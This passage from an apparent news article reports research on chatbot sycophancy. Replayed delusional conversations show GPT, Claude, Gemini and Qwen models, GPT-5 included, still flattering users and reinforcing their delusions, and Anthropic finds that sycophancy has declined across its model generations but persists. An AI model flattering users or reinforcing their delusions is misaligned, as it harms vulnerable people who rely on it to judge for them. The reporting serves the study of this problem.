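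In another test, researchers replayed parts of real delusional conversations to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. Every model gave fewer sycophantic and delusional replies than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but all still gave some. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still flattered users and reinforced delusions in the logs, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. A researcher who tested several chatbots told 404 Media that Anthropic and OpenAI had put real effort into the problem, but that not every company was making time for it.

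Anthropic's own assessment is that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared. Companies replace their models so often that the results of even a careful test soon apply to a product few people use. GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Twenty turns is also very short compared with Brooks's 300 hours of conversation, and a model that resists a strange idea at first may stop resisting it after weeks of conversation.

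The decline Anthropic reports seems at odds with the rise Sharma and colleagues found in rated conversations. Both could be real, because people can hand over their judgement to a chatbot that doesn't flatter them. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, since users often ask the chatbot to decide for them and accept what it says.
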